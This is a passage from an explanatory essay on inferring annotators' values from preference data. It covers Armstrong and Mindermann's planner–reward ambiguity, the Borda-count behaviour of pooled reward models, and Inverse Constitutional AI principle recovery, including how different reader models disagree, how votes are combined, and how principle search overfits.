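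These pairs separate the effect of length from the effect of content, yet all three explanations survive.

### Behaviour as the product of goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observed behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* contains what the person wants. The planner *p* is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skills, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's behaviour, or policy, *π*:

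$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees *π* and wants to work out *R*. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits, because a planner that produces *π* whatever reward it receives can be paired with any *R*. In the inverse reinforcement learning results above, varied situations could narrow the possibilities because the observer knew how the chooser turned rewards into choices, but they won't necessarily do so without that knowledge.

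Several pairs of planner and reward fit an annotator who tends to pick the longer response. Each amounts to a different story about her.

| Planner | Reward | Story about the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible but flawed | High for thorough answers | She wants thorough answers and judges thoroughness by length. |
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing from the responses and picks by reflex. |
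| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever she picks, 0 for the alternative | She wants exactly what she picks every time, padding included. |
| Perfectly anti-rational | The previous reward with its sign reversed | She always wants the other response and always picks the one she wants least. |
| The sensible planner, reversed | High for superficial answers | She wants superficial answers, works against her own wishes and judges thoroughness by length. |

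Few people would believe the last two stories, but all five predict the same choices for her, including on new pairs. A high score on held-out data therefore gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

A further experiment helps only if we also assume something about the annotator's planner. Suppose the researcher points out the filler and the annotator switches to the shorter response. This could mean that she never valued length, or that she does value it and the researcher's remark pressured her into choosing against her own taste. The first explanation seems more natural because we assume that people usually choose better when they know more, but we didn't get that assumption from her choices.

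### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both.

First, applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour, so the program for any pair that fits the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Second, the absurd pairs in the middle of the table are barely longer than that minimum. The "perfectly rational" pair, for example, needs only the program for the annotator's behaviour and a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the annotator would pick. Third, reversing the signs of any planner and reward adds almost nothing to the program, so an annotator who wants thoroughness is about as simple as her mirror image who wants superficiality.

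These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character, but they would first have to decide which pair is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is, and these details are messy. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as irrational, and the same person may change their mind. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might not favour the absurd pairs, but it would still fail to distinguish the annotator from her mirror image.

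Inverse Constitutional AI avoids most of the absurd explanations because its proposer model suggests ones that people would find plausible. In effect, the model supplies assumptions about human motives that it presumably learned from human writing.

A list of principles does not separate annotators' values from their mistaken beliefs, so the wording of a rule can make a choice look like one or the other without evidence. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" and "select the more thorough response" could fit many of the same choices, but the first makes the choice sound like an error and the second makes it sound like a value. One of the algorithm's two prompts asks specifically for bad traits, so which wording appears may depend on the prompt rather than the annotator.

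### Assumptions from outside the data

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we constantly judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. They think people must therefore share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and they don't conclude that people's values are unknowable.

Such assumptions can be reasonable without coming from the choices themselves. If an annotator decides between two 600-word responses in four seconds, we can infer that she hasn't read them, because we know roughly how fast people read. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet by Bob. She may want to win his money and think, judging by the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite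 goals lead to the same call. If we could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had, provided we interpreted her reasoning correctly.

Another reply is that an observer can learn some of a person's biases from data, given a few assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to give in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer the agents' goals.

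The method assumes that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. It also assumes either that the agent is close to rational or that the observer already knows the agent's goal on some tasks. A researcher could meet the last condition by paying annotators to pick whichever response contains more correct facts. If they kept picking longer responses with fewer correct facts, the researcher could estimate how far length misleads them and correct for it elsewhere. This works only if they make the same mistakes on ordinary pairs. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may use different mental shortcuts for different tasks.

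Each method's score was the share of the available reward that one could collect by pursuing the goals it inferred. Averaged over 12 kinds of agent, assuming perfect rationality gave 67%, and assuming rationality with random errors gave 80%. Using a neural network to learn the agents' biases gave 90% when the goals of some tasks were known and 86% when the network started from near-rational planning. But the network planned imperfectly. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact model of its planning recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained with known goals recovered 87%.

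When the researchers removed the near-rational starting point and learned the planner and the goals together, the share of reward recovered fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the agents' behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfectly rational agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near rationality. The agents were simulated and the tasks were simple, but the result shows that a method can predict behaviour best, even in new settings, while recovering almost nothing of the goals behind it.

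A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. Chan and colleagues give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021), where a person must choose whether to pass near a hole to reach a reward. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference, but only if the observer knows they are over-optimistic.

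### When the assumed errors are wrong

A wrong assumption about an agent's rationality can make the results much worse. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the method that assumed perfect rationality recovered 87% of the reward when the agent was perfectly rational, but only 8.5% when the agent had the same goals and sometimes made random errors.

In a mathematical analysis, Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of choice are robust to some kinds of error but very sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

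Their results concern multi-step decisions, but beliefs about consequences matter for preference pairs too. Suppose an annotator wrongly believes that a piece of code will run, and picks it for that reason. An analyst who assumes she knew it would fail will conclude that she likes broken code, or at least doesn't care whether code works.

In the padding example, a small error in the assumed size of the annotator's mistake can reverse the value attributed to her. She picks the padded response 73% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that 200 extra words add 1 to its apparent reward. That total includes both how much she values length and how much length misleads her about thoroughness. The analyst will conclude that she likes length a little (+0.2) if he assumes the mistake accounts for 0.8, but that she dislikes it a little (−0.2) if he assumes 1.2. Collecting more pairs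 of the same kind would make the estimate of the total more precise, but the analyst still couldn't tell how to divide it.

### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Most preference datasets combine choices from many people, which adds the problem of separating annotators from each other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data a model learns from. Examples include the annotator's identity or mood, a systematic bias, and the instructions for a particular batch of pairs.

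They prove that a reward model that fits a single Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's choices in such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

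In a hypothetical example, annotators rank three answers to the same question: a short one, a detailed one, and a padded version of the detailed one. Sixty percent of the annotators want brevity and rank them short, detailed, padded. The other 40% want detail above all and rank them detailed, padded, short. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against short | Against detailed | Against padded | Average |
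|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the detailed answer first, the short one second and the padded one last, an order no annotator holds. The short answer comes second even though 60% of annotators prefer it and it beats both alternatives head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count. The survey also notes that Dai and Fleisig object to the voting analogy because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect data.

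The learned ranking can also differ from the one that would benefit people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and each loses 1 unit of value when the information is included, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. Including it gains users 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the choices favour leaving it out. The principle "Select the response that leaves out financial aid" would match those choices well but would not explain why the remaining users disagree.

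If hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response, the learned ranking matches the average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this match from pooled comparisons alone, because the comparisons don't show how much each person gains or loses.

### Principles that describe nobody

The Borda result doesn't apply directly to Inverse Constitutional AI, which looks for principles that match as many choices as possible instead of fitting a reward. In the example with three answers, the verdicts that match the most choices would follow the majority on each pair. They would reproduce the ranking of the annotators who want brevity, and the conflicting choices of those who want detail would look like errors.

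A recovered list of principles can still describe a person unlike any of the annotators. Suppose half the annotators choose only by brevity and half only by warmth, and the two qualities are unrelated. Everyone picks the shorter response when it is also the warmer one, and the choices split evenly when the qualities conflict. Each principle then matches 75% of the choices, so both could easily enter the list. Together they suggest a person who cares about both qualities and feels torn when they conflict, though every annotator cares about only one.

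Suppose half the annotators choose only for brevity and the rest only for warmth. If each pair has one anonymous annotator, the data would look the same as if every annotator felt torn between the two. But if the dataset records who made each choice, and each person made enough of them, the researcher can see that brevity explains every choice by half the annotators and warmth explains every choice by the rest. In this respect, separating annotators from each other is easier than separating their values from their mistakes.

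Even without annotators' identities, a dataset may show signs of mixing different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained a model that gives each response a range of possible values instead of a single score, then measured how much of the variation in value the responses explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the model showed the same pattern, with shares of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 in the same order. The lower share for the combined data shows that something is missing from the data, but a researcher still has to find out whether it is a difference in instructions, values or mistakes.

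### Two regional groups in PRISM

In a 2024 case study on PRISM, Findeis and colleagues used Inverse Constitutional AI to look for an explanation of differences between real groups of annotators. The dataset's creators had found that annotators born in one region (Group A) ranked Mistral-7b higher than annotators did overall, while those born in another (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b lower. The creators had no concrete explanation for these differences.

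Findeis and colleagues drew Group A's lists from the 30 pairs won by Mistral-7b, and Group B's from 80 pairs in which someone in Group B rejected Llama-2-7b's response. Group A's lists favoured concise answers. Group B's were more varied but often favoured more detail. Each group's lists improved agreement with its own choices but transferred poorly to the other group's.

The two groups' lists may differ because their pairs were selected by opposite rules, not because people in one region like brevity and people in the other like detail. Mistral-7b always wins in Group A's pairs, so any trait that sets its responses apart will predict that group's choices. Group B's choices will be predicted by any trait that Llama-2-7b's responses lack, since that model always loses in those pairs. If Mistral-7b tends to be brief and Llama-2-7b tends to give less detail than its rivals, two groups with identical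 tastes could produce these lists, and the lists would also transfer poorly between groups.

Group B's apparent preference for detail may not be distinctive either. In a separate test on 7,490 PRISM pairs, Findeis and colleagues found that the "overly lengthy" principle applied to 97% of pairs and favoured the chosen response in 58% of those. Longer responses are often, though not always, more detailed, so Group B may share a preference found across the whole dataset.

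Findeis and colleagues held no pairs back for testing. They consider this acceptable for explaining existing data, but it means some principles may fit by chance. A few people could have made many of the 30 choices. PRISM's conversations cover many topics, so the groups may also have asked about different things, and some questions call for shorter answers than others.

The case study therefore supports the hypothesis that conciseness helps explain Group A's unusual liking for Mistral-7b. One way to test this would be to swap the selection rules, taking pairs in which Group B preferred Mistral-7b and pairs in which Group A rejected Llama-2-7b. If lists from Group B's new pairs also favoured conciseness, the original contrast would probably reflect the models. If Group A favoured concise answers under both rules and Group B under neither, there would be stronger evidence that the groups differ.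 Even then, Group A's members might prefer concise answers because they value brevity, or because they are reading on small screens or in a second language.

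## How the result depends on the language model that reads the principles

Whether "Select the more concise response" fits Group A's choices depends on which responses count as concise. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model determines this. When Findeis and colleagues tested principles for possible biases, they used GPT-4o-mini to read them. Its results for five principles on the 5,115 Chatbot Arena pairs are below.

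| Select the response that... | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| contains redundant information | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| is more concise and structured | 95.5% | 42.9% |
| uses more formal language | 16.0% | 53.4% |
| feels more casual and friendly | 61.2% | 43.3% |

The first two principles mean nearly the same thing, since an answer that is too long usually contains something redundant. Yet the first applied to nearly every pair and the second to about one in eight. Annotators also tended to choose the "overly lengthy" responses and reject the redundant ones.

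GPT-4o-mini probably took "overly lengthy" to mean "longer". One response is longer in almost any pair, but it is unlikely that 97% of pairs contain a response that is too long. The accuracy of "more concise and structured" is 42.9%, exactly what reversing votes that were right 57.1% of the time would give, so the model seems to have applied both principles by comparing the lengths of the responses. It apparently treated redundancy, however, as something a response either has or lacks. This is an inference from the totals, and comparing the votes on individual pairs with word counts would test it.

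The last two rows are also odd, because if one response in a pair is more casual, the other should be more formal. Yet the model found a more casual and friendly response in 61% of pairs and a more formal one in only 16%. On PRISM, the figures were 74.5% and 5.4%. The word "friendly" may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

An auditor who saw only the first principle would conclude that Chatbot Arena's annotators reward excessive length. If the inference above is right, the annotators tend to choose the longer response but avoid repetition, which is a much more ordinary preference.

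### Six models and the same principles

A different model might have given the word "overly" more weight. Clifford and colleagues measured how often models differ in this way. They sampled ten principles recovered by each of six models (DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano). All six models then applied all 60 principles to test pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. For comparison, the researchers also had the same model apply the same principles more than once.

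| Question | Agreement between different models | Agreement of one model with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does the principle apply to this pair? | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| If both say it applies, which response does it favour? | 72.2% | 80.5% |

Two models that answered the second question by coin toss would agree half the time, so 72.2% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The figure for the first question overstates how well the models agree, because most recovered principles apply to few pairs. Two models that each picked a random 10% of pairs would agree on 82% of all pairs, mainly because both would usually answer "not applicable".

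Much of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model. A single model contradicted its own vote about one time in five, even though Clifford and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, to zero. We can roughly estimate how much the models differ apart from this inconsistency. Suppose each model has a settled reading of each principle but departs from it at random, equally often on all pairs. A model that agrees with itself 80.5% of the time must depart from its settled reading on 11% of votes. Since two models agree with each other 72.2% of the time, their settled readings would have to differ on about 14% of votes. If the random departures occur mainly on borderline pairs, the true share is lower.

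Some of this is due to the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano. All five of its pairings had vote agreement between 65% and 67%, the lowest in the test, while the other pairings averaged 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as a typical model agrees with itself, but GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 73.9%. This might mean stronger models converge on similar readings. However, the results varied widely across the three datasets, so the ranking of individual pairings is uncertain.

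Disagreement on this scale can change which principles survive the filter. Suppose a principle is right on 60% of the pairs it applies to according to one reader model, and a second model reverses 28% of those votes at random. The principle's accuracy then falls to

$$0.60 \times 0.72 + 0.40 \times 0.28 = 54.4\%$$

If the reversals are not random, the second model's figure could be anywhere from 32% to 88%. Which principles end up on the final list therefore depends on the model that reads them, as well as on the model that proposed them.

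### Passing a list from GPT-4o to Claude

In 2024, Findeis and colleagues ran a simpler test of transfer between models, with more encouraging results. They took the GPT-4o list of principles that best fitted the reversed AlpacaEval labels in training and had two of Anthropic's Claude models use it to judge the test pairs.

| Judge model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 70% |
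| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% |

Both Claude models scored far higher with the list of principles than without it, but about ten points below GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues describe this as good transfer with some loss, and suggest that the principles may capture general concepts that people can also understand.

The test is easier to pass than the one by Clifford and colleagues because it compares final verdicts instead of votes on each principle. On reversed labels, a judge model can score well just by reversing its usual choices, so two models could interpret every principle somewhat differently and both still improve. The test also used only one list of principles. The result is therefore compatible with 72% vote agreement, and it doesn't show that the models interpreted individual principles in the same way as each other, or as a person would.

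### From votes to a verdict

Even if all reader models gave the same votes, a combining rule would still be needed to turn those votes into a verdict. In the invented example below, two reader models apply three principles to one pair of responses, and their votes differ only on which response is warmer.

| Select the response that... | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote of first reader model | Vote of second reader model |
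|---|---|---|---|
| has fewer factual errors | 80% | A | A |
| is more concise | 62% | B | B |
| is warmer | 58% | B | A |
| **Verdict by majority vote** | | **B** | **A** |
| **Verdict by priority order** | | **A** | **A** |

With the first model's votes, a majority vote picks B, but a priority order picks A because the principle about factual errors is the most accurate. With the second model's votes, both rules pick A.

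The two combining rules correspond to different ways of thinking. An annotator who follows the priority order won't accept a response with an error even if it is both warmer and shorter, while one who follows the majority vote will. Both annotators could hold the same three principles, and a list of those principles would not show how the annotators differ.

Which rule predicts better depends on how much the principles differ in accuracy. If each principle provides independent evidence of the annotator's choice, a principle with accuracy *a* should have a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The weights in the example are 1.39, 0.49 and 0.32. The first exceeds the other two combined, so the priority order predicts better. If the first principle were only 65% accurate, its weight would be 0.62 and the majority vote would predict better. Recovered principles often have similar accuracies, which favours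 majority voting, but they are rarely independent. For example, three versions of "select the more detailed response" can outvote a more accurate principle, even though the second and third versions add almost no new evidence.

### Rewriting the principles

Clifford and colleagues developed ICAI+, a refined algorithm, partly to leave less of the decision to the combining rule. The proposer model suggests candidate principles as before, and the reader model tries each one on up to 100 training pairs. The algorithm soon drops candidates that almost never apply or are right less than about 55% of the time. If a candidate does only slightly better than that, the proposer model rewrites it using some pairs the candidate got right and some it got wrong. The prompt for this step tells the model to add conditions, exceptions or more precise language. The process continues until 50 principles have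 passed.

The table compares combining rules on test pairs, with results averaged over three datasets and six models. The last two columns show the share of pairs on which each rule's verdict matched the judge model's.

| Combining rule | Reconstruction agreement, original principles | Reconstruction agreement, ICAI+ | Same verdict as judge, original principles | Same verdict as judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
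| Judge model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Rewriting the principles helped every rule and nearly closed the gap between the judge model and the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge did better before the rewriting partly because it could use its own preferences to make up for weaknesses in the principles. In a separate comparison, majority votes matched more choices with rewritten principles than with principles that had passed the same filter unchanged, so filtering alone doesn't explain the improvement.

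With the ICAI+ principles, the judge model and the majority vote still differ on 21.6% of pairs. Their overall scores are 0.9 points apart, so only the judge matches the annotator on about 11.3% of all pairs, and only the majority vote does on about 10.4%. The annotators' choices therefore give almost no reason to prefer either rule as a description of how they weigh their principles.

Rewriting the principles did little to make models read them alike. Vote agreement between models rose from 72.2% to 73.0%, well within the margin of error. Agreement on whether a principle applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, and Clifford and colleagues suggest that the new principles are clearer but more complex. One principle in an ICAI+ list favours metaphors "only when they creatively clarify or simplify complex concepts", so the model reading it must judge what counts as creative.

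Agreement about applicability fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, but the models may agree more closely on the ICAI+ principles once chance agreement is taken into account. The ICAI+ principles in the finished lists apply to about half of the test pairs on average, compared with about a sixth for the original ones. Two models that each picked half the pairs at random would agree 50% of the time, and they would agree more often if they each picked only a sixth.

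### Why small decision trees favour priorities

The decision tree had the lowest reconstruction agreement of the five combining rules, although it seems ideal for understanding annotators because it specifies which principle to check first and what to do next. Clifford and colleagues explain the low agreement with a lemma about the tree's size, measured by its number of leaves, which are the end points where the tree outputs a verdict.

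Suppose there are *d* principles, *d* is odd, and every principle votes for A or B. A tree that always gives the majority verdict needs at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

leaves. To see why, consider a leaf with the verdict A. By the time the tree reaches this leaf, it must have checked at least (*d* + 1)/2 votes for A. Otherwise, all the unchecked votes could be for B, and the verdict would be wrong. That leaves at most (*d* − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so the leaf covers at most 2<sup>(*d*−1)/2</sup> of the possible voting patterns. Since A wins in 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> patterns, the number of leaves with the verdict A is at least

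$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{(d-1)/2}} = 2^{(d-1)/2}$$

Allowing principles to abstain doesn't reduce this minimum. With 31 principles, the tree needs at least 32,768 leaves, far more than anyone could read or than 800 training pairs could support. A priority order over *d* principles needs only 2*d* + 1 leaves, or 63 for the same 31 principles, because its tree checks the principles in order and stops at the first one that votes for A or B.

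Researchers have to keep trees small so that people can read them and so that they don't fit noise. A small tree can represent a priority order but not an exact majority vote, so it will tend to look like a priority order however the annotators decide. With the ICAI+ principles, the trees matched the priority order on 95.5% of pairs and the majority vote on 83.7%. The experiments suggest that this limit on small trees matters in practice, although the lemma concerns exact majorities over every possible pattern of votes, and a smaller tree could come close on the patterns that actually occur.

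An annotator may weigh everything together, even if a tree that checks for factual errors and then warmth reads like an account of how she thinks. If she does, the order would come from the limit on the tree's size, as long as the first principle was slightly more accurate than the rest.

### Reading a principle alone and in a list

A judge model combines the principles differently from a majority vote, and it may also interpret each one differently because it sees the whole list at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by having six models judge whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules, shown either one at a time or all together. The rules were simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's chatbots should behave.

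In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this reply as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift of this kind, nearly always towards leniency. When the models had to record a verdict on each rule before judging the whole set, their overall judgement almost always followed from those verdicts. The inconsistency therefore came from how the models read each rule when it appeared with the others, not from how they combined the verdicts.

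Liao and colleagues also report that inconsistency grows with the size of the set. A model's verdict on the whole set conflicted with its verdicts on the separate rules in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57. Some of this growth would occur even if the model's reading of each rule didn't change, because one violation counts as breaking the whole set. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it judges a single rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% with two rules and 44% with 57. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence that the model's reading changes, since they don't depend on how many verdicts are combined.

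This result complicates the comparison between judge models and majority votes, although it concerns rule violations rather than preferences, and lists of recovered principles are usually shorter than 57 rules. When the judge and the majority vote disagree, the judge may be weighing the principles differently or adding preferences of its own, but it may also be reading the principles differently because they appear together. One could check this by asking the judge to vote on each principle in the list before giving its verdict, then comparing those votes with the reader model's.

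Liao and colleagues found that instructing models to go through every rule reduced inconsistency in three of the six models but increased it in two. Training worked better for Google's Gemma, whose inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and the two best rewritten sets both stated which rules take precedence. Adding such a statement to a set of recovered principles would probably make the verdicts more consistent, but it would describe the annotators only if they give the principles the same precedence.

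### Disagreement over rules that people wrote

Models disagree even about rules that developers have drafted with care, so bad wording may not be the only reason they disagree about recovered principles, which the original algorithm limits to ten words. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude and asked five models whether chatbot responses complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of cases.

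Unanimity among five models is a demanding standard. If each model independently had an 83% chance of giving the more common answer, any two would agree 72% of the time, as in Clifford and colleagues' test of six models, but all five would agree in only 40% of cases. Disagreement in more than half of cases is therefore about what we would expect from models that differ as much as those six.

He and colleagues also tested whether models tend to read rules narrowly, sticking to the text, or broadly, according to their purpose. They asked each model to apply the rules both ways, then checked which set of verdicts its ordinary ones resembled. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, some more strongly than others, but most read some rules narrowly. Giving every model the same interpretive instructions usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though some instructions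 worked for one rule and not another.

Models can also interpret longer documents differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete Model Spec and asked whether responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had designed the cases to force a choice between competing values, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary conversations. They traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the document's principles and wording.

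The problem persists with newer models. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes 191 disagreements among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when they labelled conversations using detailed definitions of harmful content. Most of the disagreements checked by hand were genuinely ambiguous. In these cases, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a human adjudicator could decide only by relying on a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user.

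GPT-5.4-nano made a different kind of mistake. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, it flagged content that Opus did not, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions that followed. A better model would avoid this mistake, but it might not settle a case in which the text supports two answers.

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a rule doesn't by itself determine how to apply it. Almost any action can count as following the rule on some interpretation, and a second rule for interpreting the first would itself need interpreting. He still thought rules have meaning, because people who share training and customs usually apply a rule in the same way without stopping to interpret it. Whether a reader model applies words such as "thorough" as the annotators would therefore depends on how much of their practice it shares.

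### Do people read the principles more consistently?

One reply is that people also disagree about such words. If two people would agree on which response is more thorough only 72% of the time, the models' disagreement would be due to the word's ordinary vagueness rather than a fault specific to this method.

This may be true, but the studies of recovered principles provide little evidence either way. Clifford and colleagues compared language models only with one another, and Findeis and colleagues do not appear to report any human votes on individual principles. The AlpacaFarm figure measures agreement between people about which response is better overall. People who disagree about that might still agree about which response is more concise.

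The reply also would not support the claim that a principle states an annotator's reason, because that claim depends on how the annotator herself understands the principle. A principle that states her reason can still score poorly if the reader model judges thoroughness differently than she does. And if people disagree widely about thoroughness, an auditor may interpret the principle differently from both the annotator and the model.

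Making models more consistent with one another doesn't address this, since they could all converge on a reading that annotators don't share. A direct test would be to have several people, including some of the original annotators, apply the 60 principles to the same pairs without seeing which response won. They would also repeat some votes later, as the models did. If people agreed with one another much more often than with the reader models, human votes on a sample of pairs could show which principles the models misread. If people agreed with one another no more often than the models do, the principles would need clearer wording before anyone could tell which reason each one describes.

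## Overfitting and the peculiarities of a dataset

Even a principle that everyone reads the same way can match an annotator's choices for reasons that have nothing to do with her, such as luck. In any sample of pairs, the chosen responses share some features by chance, and a search through many candidate principles will find them. Statisticians call this overfitting. It shows when the principle fails on new pairs from the same source.

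A principle may also fit a peculiarity of how researchers collected the data. If the better of two chatbots usually writes in bullet points, bullet points will keep predicting the choices in new pairs from those chatbots. Testing on more pairs from the same source would then support the principle even if annotators didn't care about bullet points.

### Principles written for a single pair

Henneking and Beger (2025) ran Inverse Constitutional AI in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, and one of the resulting principles was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq," a hot sauce. The proposer model sees one pair at a time, so it can easily describe the conversation instead of the preference. Henneking and Beger point out that the later steps filter principles but don't reword them. The algorithm also keeps a random principle from each cluster, so a very narrow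 principle can displace a more general one.

They asked the proposer model for more general principles and kept the one closest to the centre of each cluster. In a second version, they also showed the model three similar pairs at once. Neither version made much difference on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless choices. The judge model agreed with 60.65% of the test choices when it used the original algorithm's list, and with 60.55% and 60.75% when it used the new ones. With an irrelevant list, which contained rules such as preferring cats to dogs, it agreed with 56.6%, only about four points less.

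The changes helped more on UltraFeedback, where an AI model supplied the labels. Agreement rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second. For this dataset, Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, because they worried that small differences would lead to incorrect rules. That worry seems justified, since a choice between two equally good responses may be nearly random, but the proposer model still has to explain it.

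Narrow principles can make up most of a list. In one AlpacaEval run by Clifford and colleagues, using DeepSeek v3.1, the 30 selected principles had a median coverage of 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or two pairs, and a median accuracy of 100%. On the 128 test pairs, median coverage was zero, so at least half of the principles applied to none of them. Median accuracy fell to 59.7%, presumably counting only the principles that did apply.

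A perfect score on two pairs is very weak evidence. One is probably the pair the proposer model was given to explain, so the principle is almost bound to get it right. A worthless principle will get the other one right half the time.

### Searching through many candidates

Suppose a worthless principle applies to ten pairs and has an even chance of favouring the chosen response in each. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong votes. One pattern has all ten right, and ten patterns have exactly nine right, so

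$$P(\text{at least 9 of 10 right}) = \frac{1 + 10}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

An accuracy of 90% would be good evidence for this principle if it were the only one tested, but Clifford and colleagues set the original algorithm to generate 400 candidates per dataset. Among 400 independent candidates that each apply to ten pairs and predict no better than chance, about four will score 90% or more (400 × 11/1,024 = 4.3). In about a third of such searches, at least one candidate will get all ten right.

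Real searches differ from this calculation in ways that partly offset each other. Clifford and colleagues clustered the 400 candidates down to 100 before testing them, which would leave about one lucky principle instead of four. However, if each principle is certain to get its own source pair right, it needs only eight of the other nine. The probability of that is 10 in 512, which nearly doubles the expected number of lucky principles. Candidates also resemble one another, which doesn't change the expected number but makes lucky principles tend to occur together, so three variants of the same accident can look like three pieces of evidence.

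More data rules out the most extreme chance results. A principle must apply to at least 10% of pairs to pass the algorithm's coverage cut-off, which means ten pairs in a dataset of 100 and 100 pairs in a dataset of 1,000. A worthless principle will practically never get 90 of 100 pairs right, but it has a 2.8% chance of getting at least 60 right. About 11 of 400 worthless candidates would therefore reach 60% accuracy, and many recovered principles score no higher than that.

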